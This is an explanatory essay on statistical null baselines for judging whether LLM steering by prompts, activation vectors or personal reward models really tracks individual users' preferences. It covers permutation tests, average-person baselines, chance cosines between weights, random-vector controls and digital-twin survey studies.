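# Null baselines for claims that AI steering tracks individual preferences

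## What it means for steering to track one person's preferences

Steering a large language model means changing its outputs for a given person. Without steering, a model gives roughly the same reply to everyone who asks the same question, even if one person wants the full derivation and another wants two lines. Developers steer assistants to suit their users, and social scientists steer models to predict how particular people would answer a survey. Both often cite a score as evidence that the steered model follows the individual's preferences. The score is hard to interpret on its own because people share many preferences. A reply that most people like will suit most individuals, even if the model had no information about them.

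Steering tracks a person's preferences when its outputs follow what sets those preferences apart from the ones most people share. This is a stronger property than a good fit. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personalization, which can aim at a single user, from cultural alignment, which aims at a community's norms and values. The two are easy to confuse in practice because everyone belongs to communities and shares many of their preferences.

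### Three ways to steer a model

The simplest steering tool is a prompt, which is text in the model's input. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested requests such as making a passage harder to read and a little longer. To steer for one person, a developer might store the line "this user likes short, formal emails" and add it to each of that person's requests.

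Steering by activation vector changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes, layer by layer, as it processes text. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 style preferences. For a formal tone, they had a model write replies with and without the tone, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations during a new reply makes the wording more formal. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, derive the vector from a single user's conversations. When the user answers a first draft with "make it shorter", the method subtracts the draft's activations from the revision's, then averages such differences over all the user's sessions. Some limits of the technique don't depend on the user.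 Subbiah and colleagues found formal tone and bullet points among the easiest styles to induce, and rhyme and screenplay format among the hardest.

A reward model assigns a number to a response as an estimate of how much people will like it. Developers use the number to train a language model or to pick the best of several drafts. A personal reward model makes the estimate for one user. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give user *u*'s reward for response *y* to prompt *x* as

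r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers that represents the response, and V holds a few directions along which responses differ. w̄ holds the population's weights on those directions, and δ_u is how user *u*'s weights differ from the population's. If nearly everyone rewards accuracy and one user dislikes bullet points, the weight on accuracy belongs in w̄ and the dislike in that user's δ_u. If δ_u is zero for every user, they all have the same reward model.

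### Match scores and null baselines

The data behind a tracking claim form a table with people as rows and items as columns. An item may be a survey question, a song or a pair of competing replies, and each cell holds one person's rating or choice. Each row is one person's preference profile, and the weights that a reward model infers from the row can also serve as a profile. A match score measures how well a steered output fits a profile, usually as a correlation, cosine, accuracy or win rate.

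The null baseline is the match score, or distribution of match scores, we would expect if the steering did not track the person's preferences. It is rarely zero and rarely equal to the score from random guessing. Random guessing between two replies is right half the time, but if 70 percent of people prefer the same reply in each pair, a model that always picks the popular reply scores 70 percent on average without any information about the individual.

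A permutation test builds a null baseline from the data. The analyst scores each output against the person it was meant for, then repeatedly shuffles the outputs among people and scores them again. If the outputs had no connection to particular people, the score for the true pairing should fall among the scores for the shuffled ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) applies this test to a language model that predicted survey answers from a description of each respondent. The predictions accounted for 4.44 percent of the variance in how people departed from the average answer. In 10,000 reassignments, the figure never exceeded 0.036 percent. The test requires the shuffled units to be interchangeable under the null, a condition called exchangeability.

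### The four parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues split each answer in such a table into four parts, which in plain words are:

answer = item average + general tendency + particular reaction + noise

If a listener rates a jazz concert 82 out of 100 and the concert's average rating is 60, the listener's deviation is 22 points. Of these, 5 come from a general tendency to rate most things higher than other people do, and 15 come from a particular reaction, a liking for jazz. The other 2 come from a good mood and will be gone by next week.

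Estimating an item's average takes answers from many people, and estimating a person's general tendency takes answers to many items. To separate a person's particular reaction to an item from noise, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions twice and see which part of the deviation recurs. Ahn and colleagues had repeated answers for one of their datasets, in which particular reactions varied far more than general tendencies.

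The item average cannot count as tracking, since it is the same for everyone. Noise cannot count either, because no predictor can follow it; it only lowers the best score any predictor could reach. A person's particular reaction to an item clearly counts, but their general tendency to rate high or low is disputed. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, describe a rater who gives 1, 2 and 3 to stimuli that average 3, 4 and 5. That rater may like everything less, or may just use the lower end of the scale. Researchers of taste have therefore built two indices of private taste, one that includes general tendencies and one that leaves them out.

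For steering, there is a practical reason to leave out a person's general tendency. When a model chooses between two replies for the same person, the tendency adds equally to both and cancels. It also doesn't affect a correlation across one person's items, because adding a constant to every item leaves the correlation unchanged. The 5 points matter for forecasting that listener's exact survey rating, but not for choosing music for them.

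Psychologists who study first impressions faced the same problem earlier. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, distinguish normative accuracy, which a judge can reach by describing the average person, from distinctive accuracy, which requires seeing how someone differs from that average. A judge who calls a stranger more friendly than careless will usually be right without knowing anything about them. Two people's profiles can also correlate highly just because both resemble the average, so *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, subtracts the average profile before correlating partners' profiles.

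### A worked example

A small model shows how large the effect can be. In it, each person's score on an item is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for everyone, and an individual part. Across items, the shared part has variance 3 and the individual part has variance 1. Each person's individual part is uncorrelated with the shared part and with other people's individual parts, and there is no noise. Each profile then has variance 3 + 1 = 4 and standard deviation 2.

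A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. Two people have only the shared part in common, so their covariance is 3, and their profiles correlate at 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75. An output that contains only the shared part also has covariance 3 with every profile, but its standard deviation is √3, so it correlates with everyone at 3/(2√3) = 0.87. A perfect individual output, which reproduces one person's whole profile, correlates at 1.00 with that person's profile and 0.75 with anyone else's.

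A correlation of 0.87 can therefore arise without any tracking. The 3-to-1 ratio is realistic for some kinds of item. Bruder and colleagues, recalculating older data, report that one person's ratings of faces correlate on average at 0.85 with everyone else's mean rating. For artworks, the average correlation is only 0.31.

The example also shows that another person's profile is a weaker baseline than the average. The stranger's profile scores 0.75 and the average 0.87, because the stranger's quirks are errors when used to predict someone else's preferences, and averaging over many people removes them. A developer who reports "0.87, against 0.75 for a random other user's preferences" may have a system that gives everyone the same output. Swapping the system's outputs between people would reveal this, because the output for the stranger would also score 0.87.

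Real steering usually falls between these extremes. Suppose an output contains the shared part, half of the target person's individual part, and random error with variance 1. Its covariance with that person's preferences is 3.5 and its standard deviation is √4.25, so the correlation is 0.85.

| Content of the output | Score for its own person | Score for anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part only | 0.87 | 0.87 |
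| The person's complete profile | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shared part, half the individual part, random error | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The output in the last row tracks its person, as the gap between 0.85 and 0.73 shows. But it scores below the average-person baseline, which predicts each person's answer to an item as the mean of other people's answers to it.

### Three null hypotheses

"The steering does not track the person" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

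The output may not depend on the information about the person. In the example, it would still score 0.87. We can reject this hypothesis by changing the information and observing a different output, but that is a low bar. Wang and colleagues concede that a sufficiently large activation vector almost always changes what the model writes.

The output can also change with the information without moving towards what the person prefers. To measure this for rewritten texts, Chang and colleagues placed each request and each result in a space with four dimensions (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length) and took the distance between them as the error. Random targets gave a median error of 0.770, and the largest model they tested, a version of Llama 3.3, reached 0.452. Yet for that model, the median share of movement at right angles to the request, in directions nobody had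 asked for, was 0.718. Steering can also move *reward models* the wrong way. In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), most of those tested agreed better with the opinions of demographic groups when no prompt steered them towards those groups.

Even a large drop in accuracy after swapping in another person's data can be misleading evidence that steering tracks individual preferences. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, gave a language model a user's earlier articles to help it sort news into categories. Accuracy was 10.1 percentage points higher with the user's own history than with a random other user's. But a model trained without any histories scored only 2.3 points below the own-history result and 7.9 points above the random-history result, so most of the 10.1-point gap came from the harm done by the wrong history.

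Finally, the output may follow only the person's group. Prompts often describe a persona by attributes such as age or gender, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites evidence that the resulting answers miss differences of opinion within the group. In the worked example, suppose the members of a group have half of the variance of the individual part in common. An output that contains only the shared part and the group part correlates at 0.94 with every member and at 0.80 with outsiders. It beats both the average-person baseline and mismatched pairs drawn from the whole population. Only a comparison between members of the same group shows that it fits all of them equally.

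Wang and colleagues' results leave this possibility open. They built 40 simulated users from LinkedIn profiles and had another language model, acting as each user, judge pairs of replies. They summarized the wins and losses as Elo ratings, the point system used in chess. For five of the users, they compared the user's own vector with vectors from five others. On the smaller of two models, the user's own vector scored roughly 32 to 72 points higher. A vector that encoded little more than the user's occupation could produce such a lead if the other users mostly worked in different fields. The best configuration on that model scored 241 points above the unsteered model. If the two sets of ratings are comparable, another user's vector would have produced most of that gain.

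Romanova and colleagues tried a harder swap, replacing each user's history with a similar user's. The advantage of the user's own history was 3.2 points for users whose data was used in training and 0.65 points for new users (uncertainty interval −1.1 to 2.2).

### Baselines that are too low or too high

A baseline is too low if an output can beat it without tracking the person's preferences, which produces a false positive. In *APeB* (2026), a benchmark in which models pick out the item that a user went on to buy, language models scored well against randomly drawn alternatives by discarding products that obviously did not fit the query, which required no knowledge of the buyer. When a baseline is too low, a system that gives everyone what suits the average person looks personalized in its overall score, even though it poorly serves the people whose tastes are furthest from the average.

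A baseline is too high when real tracking fails to beat it, which produces a false negative. This can happen when the control contains the preference being tested. Romanova and colleagues assembled artificial histories from other users' articles, matched to the original in category and similar in content. The user's own history kept an advantage of just 0.9 points. Part of the lost advantage surely came from topic, but people who read the same kinds of articles may also share preferences, and the experiment cannot separate the two. A weak method can also hide tracking. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from personal terms in two large preference datasets, and they note that such a result could mean either that there is no individual structure or that the method failed to detect it. A developer who overlooks the second possibility may abandon a method that works, or conclude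 that people differ less than they do.

Choosing the most demanding baseline does not solve the problem, because different baselines test different things. The average-person baseline tests whether steering predicts a person better than the popular answer would. Mismatched pairs test whether the output depends on whose preferences it was meant to follow. In the worked example, the noisy output scores 0.85, which is below the average-person baseline (0.87) but above the mismatched pairs (0.73). A developer who published only one of these comparisons would hide either the real tracking or the fact that the popular answer still serves the person better.

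## How similar unrelated preference weights look

In the worked example, strangers' profiles correlated at 0.75 because the strangers shared most of their preferences. The similarity between preference weights can also be 0.75 for people who have nothing in common. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for lists of weights that are proportional to each other, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposites. Many personal reward models allow only weights of zero or more, so the cosine between two people's weights can't be negative, and unrelated people's weights look alike on average.

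### How preferences become weights

Suppose a developer rates every reply for accuracy, brevity and warmth. A user with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then has a reward of 0.6 × accuracy + 0.3 × brevity + 0.1 × warmth. The features need not have names. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a small number B of reward functions from many users' choices and give each user a weight on each function. User *u*'s reward for response *y* to prompt *x* is

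r_u(x, y) = w_uᵀ R(x, y), where every w_ub ≥ 0 and w_u1 + … + w_uB = 1

R(x, y) lists the values of the B shared functions for that response. The two conditions on the weights confine w_u to the probability simplex, which is a triangle when there are three weights, so each user's reward is a weighted average of the shared functions. For a new user, LoRe keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights, using nine choices per user in one experiment.

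Fixing the sum removes a quantity that has no bearing on which reply wins. If a user's weights all double, so do the rewards of both replies, and the order stays the same. (The size of the weights does affect how certain the model is about a choice, so the constraint also assumes that users are about equally decisive.)

Banning negative weights makes sense when everyone agrees whether a feature should count for or against something. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) study recommender systems that rank items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours such as clicks and likes. They allow only non-negative weights and replace any behaviour that is a bad sign with its opposite, such as not clicking. People don't agree in this way on matters of taste, since some users like long replies and others dislike them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore allow negative weights.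 In their test with planted preferences, a single direction restricted to non-negative weights scored at chance, while one that allowed negative weights reached 0.89. A non-negative model can represent opposite tastes only if it has a separate direction for each.

### The chance cosine

Let w and v be the weights of two unrelated people on K features, and suppose that all the weights are independent draws from one distribution. Their cosine is

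cos(w, v) = Σ w_k v_k / √(Σ w_k² · Σ v_k²)

Dividing the top and the bottom by K turns the sums into averages. When K is large, the average of w_k v_k is close to the mean of the distribution times itself, because the two weights are independent. The averages of w_k² and v_k² are both close to the mean of the squares, and so is the square root of their product. Therefore

chance cosine ≈ (mean squared) / (mean of squares)

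For weights spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean is 1/2 and the mean of the squares is 1/3, so the chance cosine is (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. The mean of the squares equals the squared mean plus the variance, so the chance cosine is high when the weights vary little compared with their mean. It is zero only if the mean is zero.

| Distribution of the weights | Mean squared | Mean of squares | Chance cosine |
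|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Half-normal (normal draws without their minus signs) | 2/π | 1 | 0.64 |
| Exponential, or uniform on the simplex | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Dirichlet with parameter a | a² | a(a + 1) | a/(a + 1) |
| Normal with mean 0, signs kept | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula also covers weights that sum to one, because dividing a vector by its sum doesn't change its direction. Dividing K exponential draws by their total gives a uniformly random point on the simplex, and two such points have a chance cosine of 0.50. The Dirichlet distribution generalizes this by starting from gamma draws, whose two means appear in the table. Its parameter *a* sets how evenly people spread their weight. The chance cosine is 0.91 at *a* = 10, where everyone's weights are fairly even, and 0.09 at *a* = 0.1, where most people care about only a few features.

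The cosine similarity between two unrelated sets of K signed, normally distributed weights averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√K. The standard deviation is 0.10 for 100 weights and 0.016 for 4,096, the length of the vectors that Eldagla and colleagues use to represent replies.

The chance cosine for short vectors has to be simulated, because the formula's derivation relies on averages that converge only when a vector has many entries. Bose and colleagues built simulated users by drawing weights on ten existing reward models from Dirichlet distributions with parameters 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For the smallest parameter, the formula gives a chance cosine of 0.001. But nearly all of each such user's weight falls on a single reward model, and it is the same model for two users a tenth of the time. Their cosine is then close to 1, and otherwise close to 0, so the average is about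 0.10. For a parameter of 0.1, the average is about 0.2, roughly twice what the formula gives. An average is a poor summary of a distribution with one cluster near 0 and another near 1, so an analyst should compare a result with the whole set of simulated cosines.

### Nulls with the wrong signs

Two unrelated sets of 100 weights, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, have an average cosine of 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Suppose a steering method infers a person's weights on 100 features, all between 0 and 1, and the developer reports a cosine of 0.72 with the weights estimated from that person's own choices. This result is slightly below the average for unrelated weights. A signed null would place it seven standard deviations above chance, which is a false positive because the signed baseline is too low.

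The opposite mistake is to draw non-negative null weights when the real ones can be negative. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users into two halves and fitted a shared reward direction to each half. The two directions, whose entries can have either sign, had an average cosine of 0.37, more than 20 standard deviations above a signed null. An analyst who used exponential weights as the null would expect 0.50 and wrongly conclude that the two directions were less similar than unrelated ones.

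If the method forces weights to be non-negative, two users' weights will look similar even if half the users would have preferred negative ones. The weights in the null should therefore have only signs that the method could have produced.

### From weights to scores

Similar weights matter only because they produce similar scores, and scores usually agree much more than weights do. Let S be the covariance matrix of the features across replies. The correlation between the scores from weights w and those from weights v is

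corr = wᵀSv / √(wᵀSw · vᵀSv)

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, this is just the cosine. Usually they are correlated, since a reply that is clear tends to be accurate and helpful too. Take ten features with variance 1, each pair correlated at 0.3. Then

wᵀSv = 0.7 Σ w_k v_k + 0.3 (Σ w_k)(Σ v_k)

The second term depends only on the two people's total weights, not on which features they favour. For unrelated uniform weights, the two terms average 1.75 and 7.5, or 9.25 together, while wᵀSw averages 10.08, which gives a ratio of 0.92, compared with 0.75 for the weights themselves. The average correlation over many random pairs is slightly higher, about 0.94, because differences in total weight cancel within each correlation. With 100 such features, the ratio is 0.99.

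Statisticians and psychologists have long known that weighted sums can agree closely even when their weights differ. Wilks (1938), in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, showed that two sums of positively correlated variables with different positive weights agree more closely as the number of variables grows. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that equal weights predict nearly as well as the best-fitting ones, provided that every predictor is coded in the right direction. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported that even random weights with the right signs could beat expert judges. This is a problem for tracking claims, because a score correlation of 0.92 can come from weights that have nothing to do with the person.

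The agreement depends on the features rising and falling together. If detail and brevity correlate at −0.5, for example, the scores of a user who cares only about detail and a user who cares only about brevity also correlate at −0.5. Items that force such trade-offs are therefore more informative about individuals than items on which one reply is better in every respect. When the data are choices between two replies, S should be the covariance of the differences between the replies, since only those differences affect the choice.

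Scores can also agree when the weights look unrelated. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a shared direction to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations, and compared it with the direction in the pretrained reward model they had started from. The cosine was 0.012, within one standard deviation of zero for random signed vectors of that length, but the scores from the two directions correlated at 0.63. The directions for the two halves of users had a cosine of 0.37, and their scores correlated at 0.92.

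Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a similar gap among personas, the characters that a model plays. They had a model choose between tasks as its default assistant and as six other characters. For each character, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts how much the character likes a task. The weights of different characters' probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. But when a probe fitted to one character was applied to another's activations, its predictions correlated with the second character's preferences at about 0.44 on average.

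Signed weights are not unique. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a developer can change the basis directions and adjust everyone's weights to compensate, without changing any prediction. If the basis functions are R₁ and R₂, a user whose reward is R₁ has weights (1, 0), a user whose reward is R₂ has weights (0, 1), and the cosine is 0. If the basis functions are instead the average of R₁ and R₂, and five times their difference, the weights become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98, although neither user's preferences have changed. A cosine between learned weights is therefore hard to interpret unless the basis is fixed for some independent reason. Scores on a common set of replies don't depend on the basis, so they are safer to compare, as long as the null is also computed from scores.

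### Correcting for shared weights

One correction is to centre each person's weights by subtracting that person's average. The cosine of two centred vectors is their Pearson correlation. This correlation averages zero when the weights are independent draws from one distribution, whether uniform, exponential or anything else.

In real data, however, typical weights differ between features. Nearly everyone weights accuracy more heavily than emoji, and centring doesn't remove that agreement. If the variance of the population's average weights across features is three times the variance of people's departures from those averages, two strangers' centred weights correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, by the same arithmetic as in the worked example.

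Subtracting the population's average weight on each feature also removes this agreement, and can change the conclusion. When Eldagla and colleagues refitted their model from different random starting points, each user's full direction had a cosine of 0.9998 between fits. Every user's direction was close to the shared one, so the personal terms contributed almost nothing to this figure. They concluded that the personal terms contained no reproducible information about the users.

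Subtracting the average leaves three problems. First, people in the same group, such as a profession, may still differ from the population in the same way. Second, features on which people differ a lot dominate the cosine, so chance results spread more widely than 1/√K suggests. If four of 100 features account for all the variation, in equal parts, the standard deviation is about 0.5 instead of 0.1. Third, the subtraction creates a bias in small samples, because departures from a sample's average must sum to zero. Among five unrelated people, the departures of any two correlate at about −0.25, so zero is too high a baseline. Among 200 people, the bias is negligible.

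An analyst can draw null weights from real people instead of guessing at distributions. Using another person's whole vector preserves the signs, the popular features and which weights tend to go together. Mixing weights from several people would break those links, and the weights would no longer sum to one. The analyst should score the same steered output against each of these vectors. Cosines between two real people's vectors would be too low a baseline, as those between strangers' profiles were in the worked example.

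With resampling, the gap between the scores of a person's own weights and the replacement weights still partly reflects group membership, unless the replacement comes from the same group. Errors in the estimated weights also affect the comparison. If the estimation method pulls everyone's weights strongly towards the average, the vectors will all be similar, and a person's own weights will barely outscore anyone else's even if their tastes differ.

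### Random vectors as controls in activation steering

For activation steering, the version of the signed null is a random vector that researchers rescale to the length of the steering vector and add to the activations in its place. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so it contains almost nothing that one person's steering vector shares with other people's.

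Gilg and colleagues used this control when they turned the assistant's probe into a steering vector. They showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks, added the vector to the activations for one and subtracted it from the activations for the other, and recorded which task the model carried out. The model chose a task in about 1 percent of answers when they steered strongly against it, and in about 99 percent when they steered strongly towards it. A random vector of equal size had no effect.

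The control rules out that any disturbance of that size would have moved the choices. It does not show that the vector follows a particular character's preferences, and in this experiment the vector can clearly shift choices without doing so. The researchers used the same vector while the model played the six other characters, and the share rose from about 5 to about 95 percent on average. Steering made even the sadist among them, whose preferences correlated negatively with the assistant's, choose benign tasks. If one vector steered six people's assistants equally well, it would beat the random control for all six without tracking any user's individual preferences.

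Gilg and colleagues also claim that the probe can predict other characters' preferences. The baseline for this claim was how well the assistant's own preferences predict each character's. It is more demanding than a random vector because it includes general preferences, which a random vector lacks. For the sadist, the baseline correlation was −0.15 and the probe's was 0.24.

Random vectors can have sizeable effects. When Gilg and colleagues removed directions from the activations instead of adding them, removing the assistant's preference direction left 98 to 99 percent of choices unchanged, but removing a random one left only 75 to 96 percent unchanged. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) added random vectors to a model's activations and compared their effect with that of a vector that steered the model away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They scaled every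 vector to change the model's word probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount, because models are more sensitive to some directions than to others, so vectors of equal length can change those probabilities by different amounts. The 320 random vectors produced, on average, 26.5 percent of the steering vector's effect.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports a clearer separation between steering vectors and controls. Across four models and seven behaviours, steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while three kinds of control, including random vectors matched by length and by their effect on unrelated prompts, stayed near zero. One possible reason the controls stayed near zero is that Raj averaged over pushes in both directions. If any disturbance shifts a model towards the same answer, that shift increases the measured effect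 of one push and decreases that of the other, so it cancels in the average. Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions, but not that each direction is the only one that works.

Luo and colleagues found that none of 320 random vectors matched their steering vector, but vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 to it had 73 percent of its effect. Two users' preference vectors may well be that similar. A stranger's vector could then produce most of the effect of the user's own, and a comparison with random vectors would not reveal this.

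Researchers have tried to make the control vectors more realistic. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) replaced uniformly random directions with differences between real activations, or between artificial activations with the same covariance. Luo and colleagues also recomputed their steering vector after reversing about half of the example pairs used to compute it, chosen at random. This keeps the same texts and procedure but randomizes which answer in each pair is labeled sycophantic.

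The scrambled vectors retained much of the original steering vector. If all the pairs differ along one direction, reversing some of them gives a vector along that direction or its opposite, and rescaling restores its full strength. In the experiment, a quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the steering vector, enough for it to fail the preset significance threshold. All four had cosines above 0.8. Using more pairs does not reliably fix this. Luo and colleagues don't consider the test invalid, but they recommend reporting these cosines alongside it, since a control that resembles the steering vector can hide a real effect.

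A vector can also beat random controls for a reason unrelated to the preference it is meant to represent. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length under different labellings of the answer options. The average standardized effect was 4.94 with the original labels and zero with the labels reversed. A developer who computes a user's vector from choices between options A and B should swap the letters before concluding that the vector represents the user's taste.

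For a claim about an individual, the useful control vectors are another user's vector, which corresponds to a mismatched pair, and the average of many users' vectors, which corresponds to the average-person baseline. The average vector's length complicates the comparison. Suppose each user's vector is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, which have equal length and are at right angles. Averaging over many users cancels the individual parts and leaves a vector only 71 percent as long. If a developer scales it back to full length, it pushes 41 percent harder than any user's own vector in the direction that everyone likes, and it may outperform them for that reason alone. Without scaling, the shared push is equal but the total disturbance is smaller, so a developer should report both versions.

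## How well the average person's answers predict anyone's

Researchers have tested the average-person baseline most thoroughly on surveys, where they steer a language model with a description of one respondent and compare its answers with that respondent's own. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the baseline was more accurate than the steered model. Two earlier studies reported that such models predict people's answers almost as well as people repeat them. But both used match scores on which predicting the same answers for everyone does well, and neither calculated the baseline's score.

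### Why one prediction for everyone scores well

Suppose three people rate three concerts from 0 to 100.

| Concert | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Jazz | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Organ | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

If we predict the average for everyone, we miss the nine ratings by 6.7 points on average. Researchers often convert this kind of error to an accuracy score by dividing it by the length of the scale and subtracting that from one, which here gives 93 percent. The score is high partly because the three people's ratings of each concert are close together. But even when answers cover the whole scale evenly, predicting the midpoint for everyone gives an average error of a quarter of the scale, or 75 percent accuracy.

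Correlation across items has the same weakness. Ana's ratings correlate with the averages at 0.97, Ben's at nearly 1.00 and Carla's at 0.96, because all three sets of ratings, like the averages, put pop above jazz and jazz above organ music. Even the predictions of a model that got every deviation from the average backwards would correlate well with a person's ratings. For Ana, it would predict 70 for pop instead of 90, 60 for jazz instead of 40, and 20 for organ music, and these predictions correlate with her ratings at 0.84.

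Correlation across people within one item avoids the problem. For the pop concert, it compares the three ratings (90, 80, 70) with the three predictions (80, 80, 80). The predictions are all the same, so they cannot show who liked the concert more, and an analyst can count the correlation as zero. If a model's predictions vary between people, raising them all by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged, so the model gets no credit for predicting that the pop concert is popular.

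This protection fails when people see different versions of an item. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a correlation above zero even when the prompt contained nothing about the respondent, because some respondents had seen different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version. An analyst can avoid this by computing the correlation separately for each version.

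Unlike correlation across one person's items, correlation across people is affected by each person's general tendency to rate high or low. A model that predicted only who gives generous ratings would score above zero on every concert, even if it had no information about who likes jazz. Subtracting the item's average and the person's own average from each answer leaves only that person's particular reaction to the item, plus noise.

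### Cronbach's four kinds of accuracy

Cronbach (1955), in *Processes affecting scores on "understanding of others" and "assumed similarity"*, worked out what goes into a score for how well people judge each other. He showed that a judge's squared error over several people and several traits is the sum of four parts:

squared error = error in overall level + error in general tendencies + error in item averages + error in particular reactions

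He named the corresponding kinds of accuracy elevation, differential elevation, stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy. A judge who always describes the average person makes no error in the overall level or the item averages. In the concert example, differences between the item averages account for 90 percent of the variance in the ratings, so this judge can be wrong only about the remaining 10 percent.

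Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, organized the similarity of two profiles along the same lines. Let m be the average profile, x a person's profile and y a steered output, and let d_x and d_y be the deviations of x and y from m. Then, across items,

cov(x, y) = var(m) + cov(m, d_y) + cov(d_x, m) + cov(d_x, d_y)

The variance of the average profile, var(m), is the same for every person and output. The term cov(d_x, m) depends on how conventional the person is, and is positive for someone who likes popular things even more than other people do. Only cov(d_x, d_y) compares how the person differs from the average with how the output differs from it. The correlation between d_x and d_y is called distinctive similarity, and a profile's correlation with m is called its normative similarity.

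Because of the conventionality term, a model that stays close to the average will fit conventional people best, whatever data it has on them. Peng and colleagues found that simulated respondents were more accurate for people with moderate political views than for people at either end. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), models filled in a personality questionnaire on behalf of 125 Facebook users, based on their posts. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 on the five-point scale, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most users in this sample scored high on openness, so predicting a high score for everyone would produce a similar pattern.

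### Why the first simulations looked successful

Later papers often repeat an 85 percent figure from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). Researchers interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and had a language model answer surveys in each person's place. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model reproduced people's answers 85 percent as accurately as they reproduced their own two weeks later. A revised version of the paper gives 83 percent when the model was given interviews, 82 percent with survey data, 86 percent with both and 74 percent with demographic details alone. The higher score with interviews than with demographic details suggests that the interviews helped, but according to Ahn and colleagues, the 2024 paper did not report how the average answer would have scored.

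Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, used a similar benchmark and published their data. They asked 2,058 Americans some 500 questions over three waves, then repeated 88 of them in a fourth. A language model received most of a person's answers and predicted their answers to the 88 questions, a kind of simulation researchers call a digital twin. The twins' accuracy averaged 71.72 percent, compared with 81.72 percent for people's own repeated answers and 59.17 percent for random guessing. Because the twins were 88 percent as accurate as people's own repeated answers, Toubia and colleagues concluded that they predicted individuals well.

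Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this test and added the average-person baseline. In their version, the twins reached 89.0 percent of retest accuracy and the baseline reached 92.6 percent. The raw scores were 81.63 points for people's own repeated answers, 75.56 for the average answer and 72.65 for the twins. A person's own earlier answers beat the average by only about six points, and the twins scored about three points below it. Dividing by retest accuracy made the twins look good because most of that accuracy requires no information about the individual.

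On some questions, the twins' answers hardly varied. In a choice between lotteries, every twin took the safer option, while the human participants were divided. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins correctly answered 54. That was not the typical human answer, and only about 10 percent of the participants gave it.

Peng and colleagues then tested digital twins of people from the same panel on 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or to apply for a job. They varied how much information they gave the model about each person.

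| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier survey answers | 0.748 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 |
| None | 0.734 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over giving it demographic details and by 0.014 over giving it no personal information. The correlation across people within an outcome averaged 0.197 for the full twins and was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins picked up some differences between people. But their answers were closer to those the model gave without any personal information (an average difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they were supposed to represent (0.252).

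Accuracy and within-item correlation can diverge because predictions can reflect the differences between people's answers better without getting any closer to those answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is off by just as much but ranks the two people correctly. In one of their studies, replacing demographic details with the full data raised the correlation for this question from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The gain in correlation matters more for choosing which user should get which reply, and reporting accuracy alone would have hidden it.

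### The average against the model in four datasets

Such omissions are common. Ahn and colleagues classified 52 papers that applied simulated human answers. By their criteria, 35 checked no more than averages, 11 also checked how widely the answers spread, and 6 compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six reported the average-person baseline. (The criteria are narrow. A paper that checks one answer per person counts as checking averages, so some of the 35 did look at individuals.)

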